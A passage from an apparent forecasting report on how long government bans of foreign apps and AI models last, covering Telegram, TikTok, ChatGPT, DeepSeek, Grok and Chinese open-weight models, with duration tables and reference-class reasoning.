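Russia's security service demanded Telegram's encryption keys under a 2016 law, and the company refused. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, formally blocked the app from 13 April 2018 with a court's approval. Telegram kept moving its traffic to new servers, many of them rented from large cloud companies, so Roskomnadzor blocked millions of internet addresses. Fortune (2020) reports that this accidentally cut Russians off from cloud services run by Amazon and Google and took down university and news websites. Telegram's Russian audience doubled to 30 million during the block, and senior Kremlin officials kept using the app. The block therefore did little harm to Russian firms that relied on Telegram, but it could interrupt service for untargeted firms that hosted their websites with Amazon.

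On 4 June 2020 Durov publicly asked the authorities to unblock Telegram, and a week later lawmakers introduced a bill to do so. Roskomnadzor lifted the block on 18 June and praised Durov's "readiness" to combat terrorism and extremism, according to Meduza's *Russia gives up and unblocks Telegram* (2020). Freedom House (2020) described the decision as contingent on Telegram's cooperation in terrorism and extremism cases.

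Roskomnadzor presented the outcome as a concession by Telegram, but there is no public evidence that Telegram ever handed over the encryption keys, and its refusal to do so was the reason for the block. A government that can't enforce a ban has a motive to describe lifting it as a deal. Researchers should therefore record the official reason for lifting a block separately from the most likely one.

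This failure is a poor guide to later Russian blocks. Since 2019, Russian law has required internet providers to install state-controlled equipment that can intercept and manipulate traffic. By February 2026, Roskomnadzor had also blocked 469 VPN services, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026). Forecasters should check whether a government has bought better equipment before expecting a block to fail because an earlier one did.

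### Blocks meant to replace a foreign service

Russia had a domestic substitute ready when it restricted Telegram again in 2026. The social network company VK launched the messaging app MAX in March 2025, and the government soon named it the national messenger. Since September 2025, sellers have had to preinstall it on new phones and tablets. Human Rights Watch reports that authorities moved school and university communications to MAX and threatened housing associations with fines to get them to switch.

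At the same time, Russia made the foreign alternatives worse. Roskomnadzor restricted voice and video calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, and in November it began degrading WhatsApp to push users towards MAX, according to the analysis site Re: Russia. In February 2026 it began slowing Telegram, and two days later Russia announced that it had blocked WhatsApp for allegedly breaking Russian law. Dawn's *Russia blocks WhatsApp and Telegram* (2026) notes that MAX lacks end-to-end encryption, which would prevent its operator from reading users' messages.

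Priyanka, Ortwein and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Super-App*, compared daily installations of MAX from Google's app store with the dates of these restrictions:

| Period | Peak daily installations of MAX | What happened at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2025 | About 823,000 (weekly average) | Limits on WhatsApp and Telegram calls, and the start of the move of school chats to MAX |
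| Late November and early December 2025 | About 480,000 (weekly average) | Telegram disruptions and limits on apps such as FaceTime |
| Late March 2026 | Nearly 2.9 million | Major Telegram outages, and pressure on state employees to use MAX |

The figures can't separate the effect of losing Telegram from the effect of official pressure to use MAX, because both happened at the same time. People can also install MAX and keep using Telegram. In February 2026 MAX had 77.5 million monthly users in Russia, but Telegram still had 95.7 million, only 280,000 fewer than in January. WhatsApp lost 9 million over the same month.

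A government that wants compliance has a reason to restore a service when the provider gives in. A government that wants a replacement has much less reason, because restoring the foreign service would help it win back users. Facebook had reportedly built software by 2016 that could have hidden posts from users in China, but the Chinese block remained. The two motives have produced very different durations:

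| Apparent aim of the block | Blocks | Lifted within a month | Lifted within a year | Not lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 14 | 6 (43%) | 11 (79%) | 1 (7%) |
| Replacement (China, Iran, and Russia since 2022) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The contrast is partly circular, because once a block has lasted for years, it is easy to conclude that the government wanted a replacement. Forecasters can avoid this by classifying a new block using evidence from before or shortly after it starts. An order to preinstall a domestic rival, or to move schools and public services onto it, is a strong sign that the government wants a replacement. A precise list of demands suggests that it is willing to bargain. Vietnam's Telegram block is the unresolved case in the first row. The government cited compliance, but the domestic messaging app Zalo has 79 million monthly users, so the block may belong in the second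 row.

Even a government that wants to replace some services may bargain over others. Russia unblocked the gaming platform Roblox in June 2026, about six months after blocking it, and a senior member of parliament suggested that Telegram could be next (Infox.ru, *Депутат Свинцов*, 2026). Roblox does not compete with MAX in the way that Telegram does. In late July the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks with Telegram were continuing, though without much activity on the company's side, and he had earlier said that any foreign service could return if it obeyed Russian law (Kazakov, *Контакты России с мессенджером Telegram продолжаются, заявили в Кремле*, 2026). Two days after the July remarks, Kommersant reported that the security service had charged Durov with assisting terrorism. Officially, Telegram can return if it complies, but the promotion of MAX and the charge against Durov make an early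 return less likely.

### Why these durations do not fit ownership cases

India's two TikTok bans show how much the reason for a ban affects how long it lasts. In April 2019 a court had the app removed from stores over pornography and risks to children. TikTok pointed to the millions of videos it had deleted, and the court lifted its order after three weeks. In June 2020 the government blocked the app mainly because of its Chinese ownership. If this block had lasted the median time for the 18 blocks in the table, it would have ended in about January 2021. The government made it permanent that month, and it is still in force more than six years after it began. The second ban also reached every user and followed a deadly border clash, but both bans involved the same app in the same country within 15 months.

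A platform can delete videos, appoint a local representative or pay a fine, but these steps don't change who controls it, so they don't address the fear that a foreign state could compel the owner to hand over data. For much the same reason, the US Commerce Department rejected the changes that Kaspersky offered. The owner can sell the service, but the sale may require the consent of the owner's home government, as it did for TikTok's algorithm. A median of seven months would therefore probably far understate how long a restriction of this kind lasts.

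Governments concerned about a service's foreign ownership sometimes compromise. In 2026, Canada let TikTok keep its offices on conditions that left ByteDance as the owner. But the Canadian government had never tried to stop people from using the app, so the case is weak evidence of how a nationwide block would end.

Among AI services, Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT over data protection and the 2026 blocks of the chatbot Grok over its content resemble the compliance cases, because the provider could change the product to address the objection. A block based on the nationality of a model's developer is different, because changing the product would not address the reason for it.

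## Restrictions on foreign AI models, 2023 to 2026

At least ten national governments restricted a foreign AI service by name between March 2023 and November 2026. Nearly all the measures concerned ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Grok. Governments soon lifted most of those that cut off ordinary users, usually after the provider changed something they had objected to. Bans on use by officials have lasted much longer.

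### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, announced that the American company OpenAI must stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had been public for four months. The authority cited a fault on 20 March that had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details to other users. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages.

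The order applied only to OpenAI, which responded by cutting off everyone in Italy. The order belongs at level 4 because it did not require internet providers to block anything. Level 4 measures usually leave people with a working copy of an app, but here users lost as much access as they would have under a nationwide block.

In April the authority listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI explained how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and asked users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. The company contested the fine, which did not limit anyone's use of the service.

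*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers. It used the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries to cancel out anything that affected them all at once. Italian output fell by about half for two business days, after which there was no measurable effect. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, so many people probably found another way to reach ChatGPT.

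A drop of half is surprisingly large for a four-month-old tool, and an estimate based on two days could easily reflect unrelated events. The quick recovery is more plausible, but it may not apply to a company that has built a model into its products. A bank, for example, can hardly run its customer service through a VPN the way a programmer can use one for an afternoon.

### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its free chatbot was the most downloaded app in Apple's American store. Governments began to restrict it almost at once:

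| Made public | Government | Measure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2025 | United States | The Navy tells personnel not to use it, and a Pentagon technology agency blocks the chatbot | 2, part of government |
| 30 January | Italy | Order to stop processing the data of people in Italy | 4 |
| 3 February | Taiwan | Ban on use by government agencies | 2 |
| 4 February | Australia | Removal from government systems and devices | 2 |
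| Early February | South Korea | Foreign, trade and defence ministries block access on their computers | 2, part of government |
| 6 February | Canada | Restrictions on some government devices | 2, part of government |
| 17 February | South Korea | Suspension of new downloads | 4 |
| 9 July | Czech Republic | Ban on use in public administration | 2 |

Italy's Garante had asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante issued its order two days after the request. It had not publicly lifted the order by early 2026. The Garante had used the same kind of power against OpenAI, which negotiated and was back within a month. Willingness to negotiate may therefore affect how long a data-protection order lasts as much as the provider's nationality does. DeepSeek did negotiate with Italy's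 competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

South Korea restricted DeepSeek differently for officials and the public. Three ministries blocked it on government computers over data collection and possible leaks. The Korea Times mentioned these blocks in October 2026 and did not report that any had been lifted. For the public, the privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended from 15 February, but existing users could keep using it. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek stopped one of these transfers and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days.

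American states moved faster than the federal government. Texas barred DeepSeek from state devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia did so in February. *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* (Stan, 2026) adds Tennessee to the list and reports that the Commerce Department had also banned the chatbot on work devices. Most federal agencies remained free to make their own decisions about DeepSeek until late July 2026.

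Germany's best-known action against DeepSeek was weaker than many headlines implied. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told Apple and Google that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending German users' data to China, and asked them to consider removing the app. European law requires platforms to review such a notice but lets them decide how to respond. Because of this, and because the commissioner is a regional official, the notice counts as a warning in the separate record for regional authorities, and Germany has no national restriction on DeepSeek in this count.

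The Czech ban of July 2025 followed a warning from the national cybersecurity agency about DeepSeek's apps, website and API. The agency exempted open-source DeepSeek models that an organisation runs on its own machines without connecting to DeepSeek's servers. The American order of 2026 made no such distinction between the hosted service and the downloadable model.

Ireland, France, Japan and India voiced concern about DeepSeek in early 2025, but by the end of the year none had restricted it by name for the public or the whole government. Data regulators in Ireland and France questioned the company, and Japan's digital minister advised officials to be careful with it. India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid both DeepSeek and ChatGPT on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents.

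### Grok and other American models

In early January 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were turning photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Many of the images spread on X, the social network that Grok is built into. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines in the middle of the month. Malaysia's regulator had already sent the company notices and considered its reply inadequate because the reply relied mainly on users to report abuse.

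All three governments restored access within about three weeks after the company promised or introduced safeguards. They objected to what Grok produced, and none of their stated reasons involved its American ownership. In July 2025, a Turkish court had ordered a narrower block on particular Grok posts that insulted President Erdoğan, leaving the chatbot available.

China's restrictions on American models are harder to date. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to register public chatbots and submit them for security assessment, but the rules name no American provider. Chinese internet filters also block ChatGPT's website, but the authorities have not published an order that would date the block. The July 2026 alert about certain versions of Claude Code and the security minister's September speech about two American models were official warnings.

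OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve users in China and Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its refusal to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. The eighth coding rule treats these as withdrawals that no authority ordered, so the base rate excludes them. A government has little reason to ban a service that its citizens can't officially buy, so the scarcity of formal Chinese and Russian bans on American models does not show that either government tolerates them.

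### Which restrictions on private users ended

Six of the measures described so far limited what private users could do:

| Government and service | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 4 weeks |
| Italy, DeepSeek | 30 January 2025 | Not lifted by early 2026 | More than 11 months |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 10 weeks |
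| Indonesia, Grok | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 3 weeks |
| Malaysia, Grok | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 12 days |
| Philippines, Grok | Mid-January 2026 | 21 January 2026 | About 1 week |

Five of the six ended within 11 weeks, each after the provider made changes or promises. That is faster than the median of seven months for blocks of social platforms, but the sample is tiny and three cases arose from the same scandal. AI companies may also find it easier to comply. xAI could restrict an image feature for everyone with a software change, whereas a social network has to keep finding and deleting new posts.

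There is no comparable list of lifted device bans. By the end of 2025, no government had publicly ended its government-wide ban on DeepSeek, and in 2026 the United States extended its own restrictions.

### The American order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying and using DeepSeek products in Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, issued under the 2018 supply-chain Act. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, issued it on 24 July 2026. The department posted it for public inspection on 19 October, and the Federal Register published the notice the next day. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) sets out the main terms:

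| Issue | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purchases | Agencies must exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates at once, including from approved product lists and online marketplaces |
| Existing systems | Agencies must remove the products immediately or seek an exception |
| Other companies' products | The removal duty extends to products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations" |
| Systems not covered | National security systems and certain highly classified systems |
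| Exceptions | An agency must apply in writing within 60 days and show a compelling reason, such as harm to a critical task. CISA decides |
| Before removal is complete | The department encourages agencies to monitor network traffic, log activity and flag anything unusual |

The order was in force for 87 days before the public could read it. If the 60-day period for exceptions began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, nearly four weeks before publication. Agencies presumably received the order directly, but a software firm whose product included a DeepSeek model may not have known in time to ask its government customers to apply for an exception.

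The rule on other companies' products that use DeepSeek is the hardest part of the order to carry out. An agency can search its own computers for DeepSeek's app, but it can't easily tell which model an outside contractor's chatbot uses. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes such products as a major tracking problem. The 2017 Kaspersky directive avoided it by exempting other companies' products that contained Kaspersky code. A forecaster should therefore expect agencies to take longer to comply with the DeepSeek order than with the Kaspersky directive, even though the DeepSeek order demands immediate removal.

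Most of the department's reasons concern the hosted service. It cited the location of DeepSeek's servers in China and the personal data the company collects when people create accounts. It also warned that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the security research it cited on this point examined DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order therefore covers more than most of the department's published evidence supports. The supply-chain council's recommendation and supporting evidence, which are not public, may contain a stronger case against the downloadable models.

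Congress had already passed laws covering the systems that the order leaves out. According to Bot Mutiny, citing a TechCrunch report, a December 2025 law targeted the use of DeepSeek in national security systems run by intelligence agencies. The defence law of the same month also required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Together with the July order, these laws cover most of the federal government.

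Beijing objected, but its response was mild compared with its trade measures against Australia after the Huawei ban. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed stretching the idea of national security and would protect its companies' rights. A month after the order became public, Trump and Xi held a friendly meeting in Shenzhen. A limit on government purchases apparently did too little harm to disturb relations between them.

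### The withheld Entity List entry

The administration had already decided against a more provocative step, adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. In 2025 a committee of officials from several departments approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June 2026 that the administration had not made the entries because it feared worsening tensions with Beijing. No entry for DeepSeek had become public by late November.

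Officials normally publish a listing soon after such a vote, so a forecaster who knew about the vote would have given a high probability of a listing within months. But no listing had appeared by June 2026, at least five months after the vote, or by late November, another five months later. A committee's approval is weaker evidence of a coming listing than it looks when the president wants something from the target's government. Most forecasters could not have used the approval anyway, because the public didn't learn of it until June 2026.

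The US government can restrict use of a foreign AI model while holding back an Entity List entry for its developer. The administration held back DeepSeek's listing, which would have limited exports to the company but not Americans' use of its models. Five weeks after Reuters reported the delay, Homeland Security signed an order that limits use in government but not exports. A question about whether Washington will "blacklist" DeepSeek could therefore have resolved either way in 2026, depending on whether "blacklist" meant an Entity List entry or a limit on government use.

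Officials also discussed broader limits on Chinese models in July 2026 but had announced none by late November. On 18 November, Reuters reported that the administration was instead considering whether to require American companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese AI models. The aim was to discourage their use without new restrictions that might anger business or Beijing, according to the report, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A disclosure rule might count as a condition on use under the third coding rule, but if it covered all Chinese models it would be a general rule and would not enter the base rate.

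In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many different models, were all Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all companies, but the ranking suggests that a ban on private use would force many American firms to replace models they rely on. High replacement costs slowed the restrictions on Huawei and DJI.

### Distillation, a different complaint

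In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies of copying American models' abilities through *distillation*, in which a developer puts large numbers of questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Developers commonly do this with their own models. The agencies called the Chinese campaign "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

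The September advisory is an official warning that names providers, but it concerns harm to American developers, whereas earlier warnings about DeepSeek concerned harm to its users. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, treats distillation as an attack on the model whose answers the copier collects. Barring American firms from using the resulting model would punish the copier without stopping the copying. American developers can instead detect and close suspicious accounts, and the government can use export controls or sanctions. A forecaster should therefore treat the advisory as weaker evidence of a coming ban on use than a warning of the same rank about spying or sabotage.

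Homeland Security signed the DeepSeek order in July, before the advisory existed, so the advisory did not cause the order, even though it became public six weeks before the order did.

### The House committees' report

On 29 April 2026, Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, began a joint investigation. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named four developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and Moonshot makes Kimi, whose newer versions rank among the best open-weight models.

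The report of 20 November made five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to trace.
2. Companies choose the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
3. Much of the apparent Chinese progress relies on abilities copied from American models.
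4. China promotes open-weight models deliberately, with state money, to make other countries dependent on them.
5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss dangerous behaviour.

The first two findings rest partly on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere. Evidence from three companies can show how such use happens, but not how common it is. The fifth finding has better support in cybersecurity than elsewhere. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, about as well as an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US government's standards institute also judged it the most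 capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

The fourth finding includes the risk that an American company could lose future versions of a Chinese model because of a decision in China. Some Chinese developers' new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Losing access would disrupt the company's business as a domestic ban would, but it would count as a Chinese export control rather than a ban.

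The committees made 12 recommendations. Smalley describes several of them, which would restrict companies to very different degrees:

| Recommendation | Effect on a company that uses a Chinese model |
|---|---|
| Build an American open-weight AI programme | None, beyond an alternative to switch to |
| Set a standard for where models come from | It may have to trace and disclose its models |
| Create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product | It may have to disclose the model inside its product |
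| Evaluate Chinese models systematically | None directly, though a bad result could lead to a warning |
| Bar Chinese models from federal contract work | It would have to stop using them for that work (level 3) |
| Bar them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure | It would have to stop if it performs such functions, even without a federal contract |

None of these measures would stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer guests' questions. The House Committee on Homeland Security likewise described the report as a call to remove Chinese open-weight models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Even the two chairmen most closely identified with the issue did not ask for a general ban on private use. The critical-infrastructure proposal is the most likely to surprise businesses, because it would apply to some private firms that never deal with the government.

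Two of the recommendations would also make the DeepSeek order easier to enforce. If suppliers had to provide a bill of materials listing the models in their products, an agency could check whether a tool contained one from DeepSeek. If Congress or the administration adopts this requirement before further bans, those bans may become more likely because officials will be able to enforce them.

A ban on all "Chinese-developed" models would remove Kimi from federal contract work without naming Moonshot, so it would count as a general rule under the fourth coding rule. A question about whether the United States will restrict Kimi should therefore state whether such a ban is enough for a "yes".

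Alibaba already faces a narrower measure. In 2026 the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company, which restricts the Defense Department's dealings with it. A lawsuit has temporarily suspended one consequence, but the department's buyers must still apply the listing for all other purposes. The listing belongs at level 3 because it names Qwen's developer and covers part of the government. It was not a response to the joint investigation's findings, and private companies can still download Qwen.

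### Bills and the new Congress

Members of Congress proposed much wider restrictions than the government adopted. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology, which might have applied to private users of DeepSeek's models. A bipartisan bill in February 2025 would have banned DeepSeek from federal devices. Another bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, would have barred federal agencies from using models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea unless an exception applied. The Department of Homeland Security eventually banned DeepSeek across civilian agencies under a law passed in 2018.

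A more recent bill, which Congress advanced in early September 2026, would encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such a law could make government warnings about Chinese models more frequent without adding any restrictions. The share of warnings that lead to bans would then fall, and a base rate from earlier years would be too high.

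Any bill that does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships in January. Their successors can continue the investigation or drop it. A complete change of direction seems unlikely, because members of both parties sponsored the device bill and the No Adversarial AI Act.

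The new majority may have more influence on which measures are chosen. It will not have to protect Trump's relations with Xi, so it could press for restrictions that the administration prefers to avoid. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The annual defence law is the most likely way to avoid a veto, since presidents rarely refuse to sign it. Congress used it against Kaspersky, Huawei and DJI, and in December 2025 against DeepSeek. Amendments to the next defence bill are therefore more useful to forecasters than stand-alone bills about Chinese AI.

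### Governments at each level, and how long they took

The count below includes only national measures that name a provider. A government appears at every level it reached, even if it later lifted the measure.

| Level | Governments | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning, advice or inquiry only | China (Claude Code), France, India, Ireland and Japan (DeepSeek) | At least 5 |
| 2. Device ban, whole government | Australia, Czech Republic, Taiwan (all DeepSeek) | 3 |
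| 2. Device ban, part of government | Canada, South Korea, United States (all DeepSeek) | 3 |
| 3. Procurement exclusion | United States (DeepSeek in civilian agencies, Alibaba in the Defense Department) | 1 |
| 4. Removal from app stores, suspended downloads or withdrawal by the provider | Italy (ChatGPT, DeepSeek), South Korea (DeepSeek) | 2 |
| 5. Bar on new sales | None | 0 |
| 6. Forced divestiture | None | 0 |
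| 7. Nationwide block | Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines (all Grok) | 3 |

Ten governments reached level 2 or higher. Seven of them restricted DeepSeek, but none blocked it nationwide. With only seven cases, the true rate of national blocks could still be as high as about 35%, so the AI cases alone don't rule them out. The pattern is the same for TikTok, which no government with a device ban later blocked nationwide.

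The ratio of ten restrictions to five warnings is not a base rate, because bans are easier to find than lapsed inquiries. A full search of regulators' statements from early 2025 would probably add many more names to the first row.

Where a first official concern can be dated, the waiting times were mostly very short:

| Government and service | First official concern | Restriction made public | Wait |
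|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | None before the order | 31 March 2023 | None |
| Italy, DeepSeek | 28 January 2025: the regulator questions the company | 30 January 2025 | 2 days |
| Taiwan, DeepSeek | 31 January 2025: the digital ministry advises agencies against it | 3 February 2025 | 3 days |
| Australia, DeepSeek | 28 January 2025: the science minister urges caution | 4 February 2025 | 7 days |
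| Malaysia, Grok | 3 January 2026: the regulator raises concerns | 11 January 2026 | 8 days |
| South Korea, DeepSeek downloads | 31 January 2025: the regulator plans to question the company | 17 February 2025 | 17 days |
| United States, DeepSeek in civilian agencies | 24 January 2025: the Navy warns personnel | 19 October 2026 | 21 months |

Five of the six governments acted in under three weeks. They used existing powers to restrict free hosted services, and officials or users could switch to another chatbot the same day. The American order took 21 months, but it went through a slower procedure and also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. It is the closest precedent for a restriction on Chinese open-weight models, so 21 months is a better starting point than one week for forecasting such a restriction.

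All seven waits come from cases that ended in a restriction, so they understate the typical delay. The April 2026 investigation offers a way to correct this because it named its targets before anyone knew the outcome. By late November, Moonshot and MiniMax had each gone almost seven months without a national restriction that named them. The two-year follow-up period for both companies ends on 29 April 2028.

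## Which past cases resemble an AI model

Kimi, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a component that American companies build into their own systems, a chatbot that sends users' questions to its developer, and a set of files that anyone can download. Each description suggests a different group of past cases. At least 15 of the 70 states (21%) in the Huawei sample have limited Huawei's equipment, but only one of the 70 blocked TikTok nationwide mainly over foreign control. A forecaster's starting probability could therefore differ by a factor of 15 depending on which group they use.

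### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that we can classify an event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. He argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of the problem, not just the one that defines probability as a frequency, as many philosophers had thought. The view that a probability is a person's degree of belief has one too, so calling 21% a personal judgement doesn't avoid the problem. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly argues that when a doctor judges one patient's chances, the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should guide the judgement.

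The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class that still has reliable statistics. But Kimi belongs to several narrow classes, and his advice gives no way to choose among them.

Statisticians have a method for deciding whether a narrower class is worth using. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) scores a way of dividing the cases:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of separate rates the forecaster estimates, and *L* is the probability those rates give to the outcomes that occurred. A lower score is better, so an extra rate is worth adding only if the improved fit lowers the score by more than the higher *k* raises it.

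| Cases | AIC with one rate for all | AIC with two rates |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok device bans in 70 states, divided by Huawei score (3–4 or 1–2) | 62.9 | 55.9 |
| The 20 invented warnings about foreign apps, divided by whether there was a military dispute | 26.4 | 25.9 |

The first division clearly helps, so a forecast of a device ban should account for a state's treatment of Huawei. The second is close to a tie. Twenty cases are too few to show whether the forecaster should start from 30% or 50%.

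AIC can only compare ways of dividing cases whose outcomes are known. Governments have restricted very few open-weight models, so no statistical test can yet show whether governments treat them like telephone masts or like video apps. The forecaster has to ask why governments restricted the earlier products and whether the same reasons apply to a model.

### Network equipment: embedded and costly to remove

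The comparison with Huawei depends on three premises: customers build the product deep into their systems, removing it is slow and expensive, and delay therefore makes a later restriction more costly. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen of the two committees wrote in the foreword to their report that small and rural carriers kept buying Huawei equipment after the 2012 warning because it was affordable and worked.

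Good evidence supports the first premise. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses a Qwen model to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, and that DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built its main coding model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, which the public learned only when an independent developer identified the base model.

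The second premise is weaker. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. British phone companies got seven years to remove Huawei's 5G equipment. The committees' own warnings differ. Smalley reports that they predicted removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, while the foreword says that replacing them can take "months of work".

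For many companies, the main cost of a ban would be the higher price of the substitute. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li 2026), an article in a Chinese state magazine, describes Lindy.ai, a San Francisco startup that makes AI assistants. Its founder told the American broadcaster NPR that the company had been spending more on Anthropic's models than on the salaries of over two dozen employees. Moving to DeepSeek's V4 model cut its AI bill by 90%. If a ban forced Lindy.ai to move back, that bill would rise tenfold, although a cheaper American model might reduce the increase.

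A government can order a quick switch of AI models more easily than a quick replacement of phone masts, so delays for most uses of AI would probably be shorter than they were for Huawei. But higher running costs recur every year, which gives companies a lasting reason to lobby against a ban.

### Consumer apps: data on foreign servers

TikTok is a good comparison for DeepSeek's own chatbot, because both send users' data to companies subject to Chinese law. A government can also restrict both through app stores and internet providers.

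The best objection is that a downloaded model does not need to send anything to its developer. According to IANS, the House committees accept that user data is much less likely to reach China if the model runs on American servers. Fortune (2026) describes Chinese companies' release of downloadable models as almost a proactive answer to such worries. Some customers are still cautious. DoorDash's leaders have said they will keep the company's most sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese models for routine analysis.

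Even a hosted chatbot's users would lose less from a ban than TikTok's users would. People who lose a social network also lose contacts and an audience, and the American court that blocked the WeChat ban gave weight to users who had no other practical way to reach their families. Chatbot users can usually switch to another chatbot the same day, so a ban on a hosted chatbot should meet less public resistance than a ban on a social network.

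### Published software: copies nobody can recall

An open-weight model also resembles open-source software, which developers publish for anyone to copy and change. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the text of an industry letter of 24 July, makes this comparison and points out that the US military and federal agencies rely on open-source software. The letter had 32 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

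One precedent is strong encryption software, which the United States treated as a weapon for export purposes in the early 1990s. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators dropped a criminal inquiry into Zimmermann in 1996 without bringing charges, and the government relaxed most of the export rules in 2000. The case does not belong in the base rate because these were export controls, but it shows how little a government can do about software that people have already copied.

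However, software can lose its value even if nobody can recall it. A company may keep using a downloaded model after a ban on new versions, but its competitors will move on to better ones. Kaspersky's antivirus software became nearly useless soon after its updates stopped. An old language model would keep doing the tasks it already does, so a ban on new versions would have a slower effect.

The right comparison depends on how the customer gets the model:

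| How the customer uses the model | Closest analogy | Whom a government can order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own app or online service | Consumer app | The developer, app stores and internet providers |
| Through a domestic cloud company that runs a copy | Published software, but with a few large distributors | The cloud company |
| As a copy on the customer's own servers | Published software | The customer |
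| Inside another company's product | Network equipment | The seller, if officials can identify the model |

A hosted service therefore belongs with consumer apps. An open-weight model starts out like published software and becomes more like network equipment as companies build it into products. Kimi appears in all four rows, so anyone asking about "banning Kimi" needs to specify which uses they mean.

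### Enforceability and cost

The House chairmen argue that waiting would leave Washington with little choice but "another costly rip and replace effort". Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security for a lower upfront cost. If he is right, official warnings alone will do little to change what they buy.

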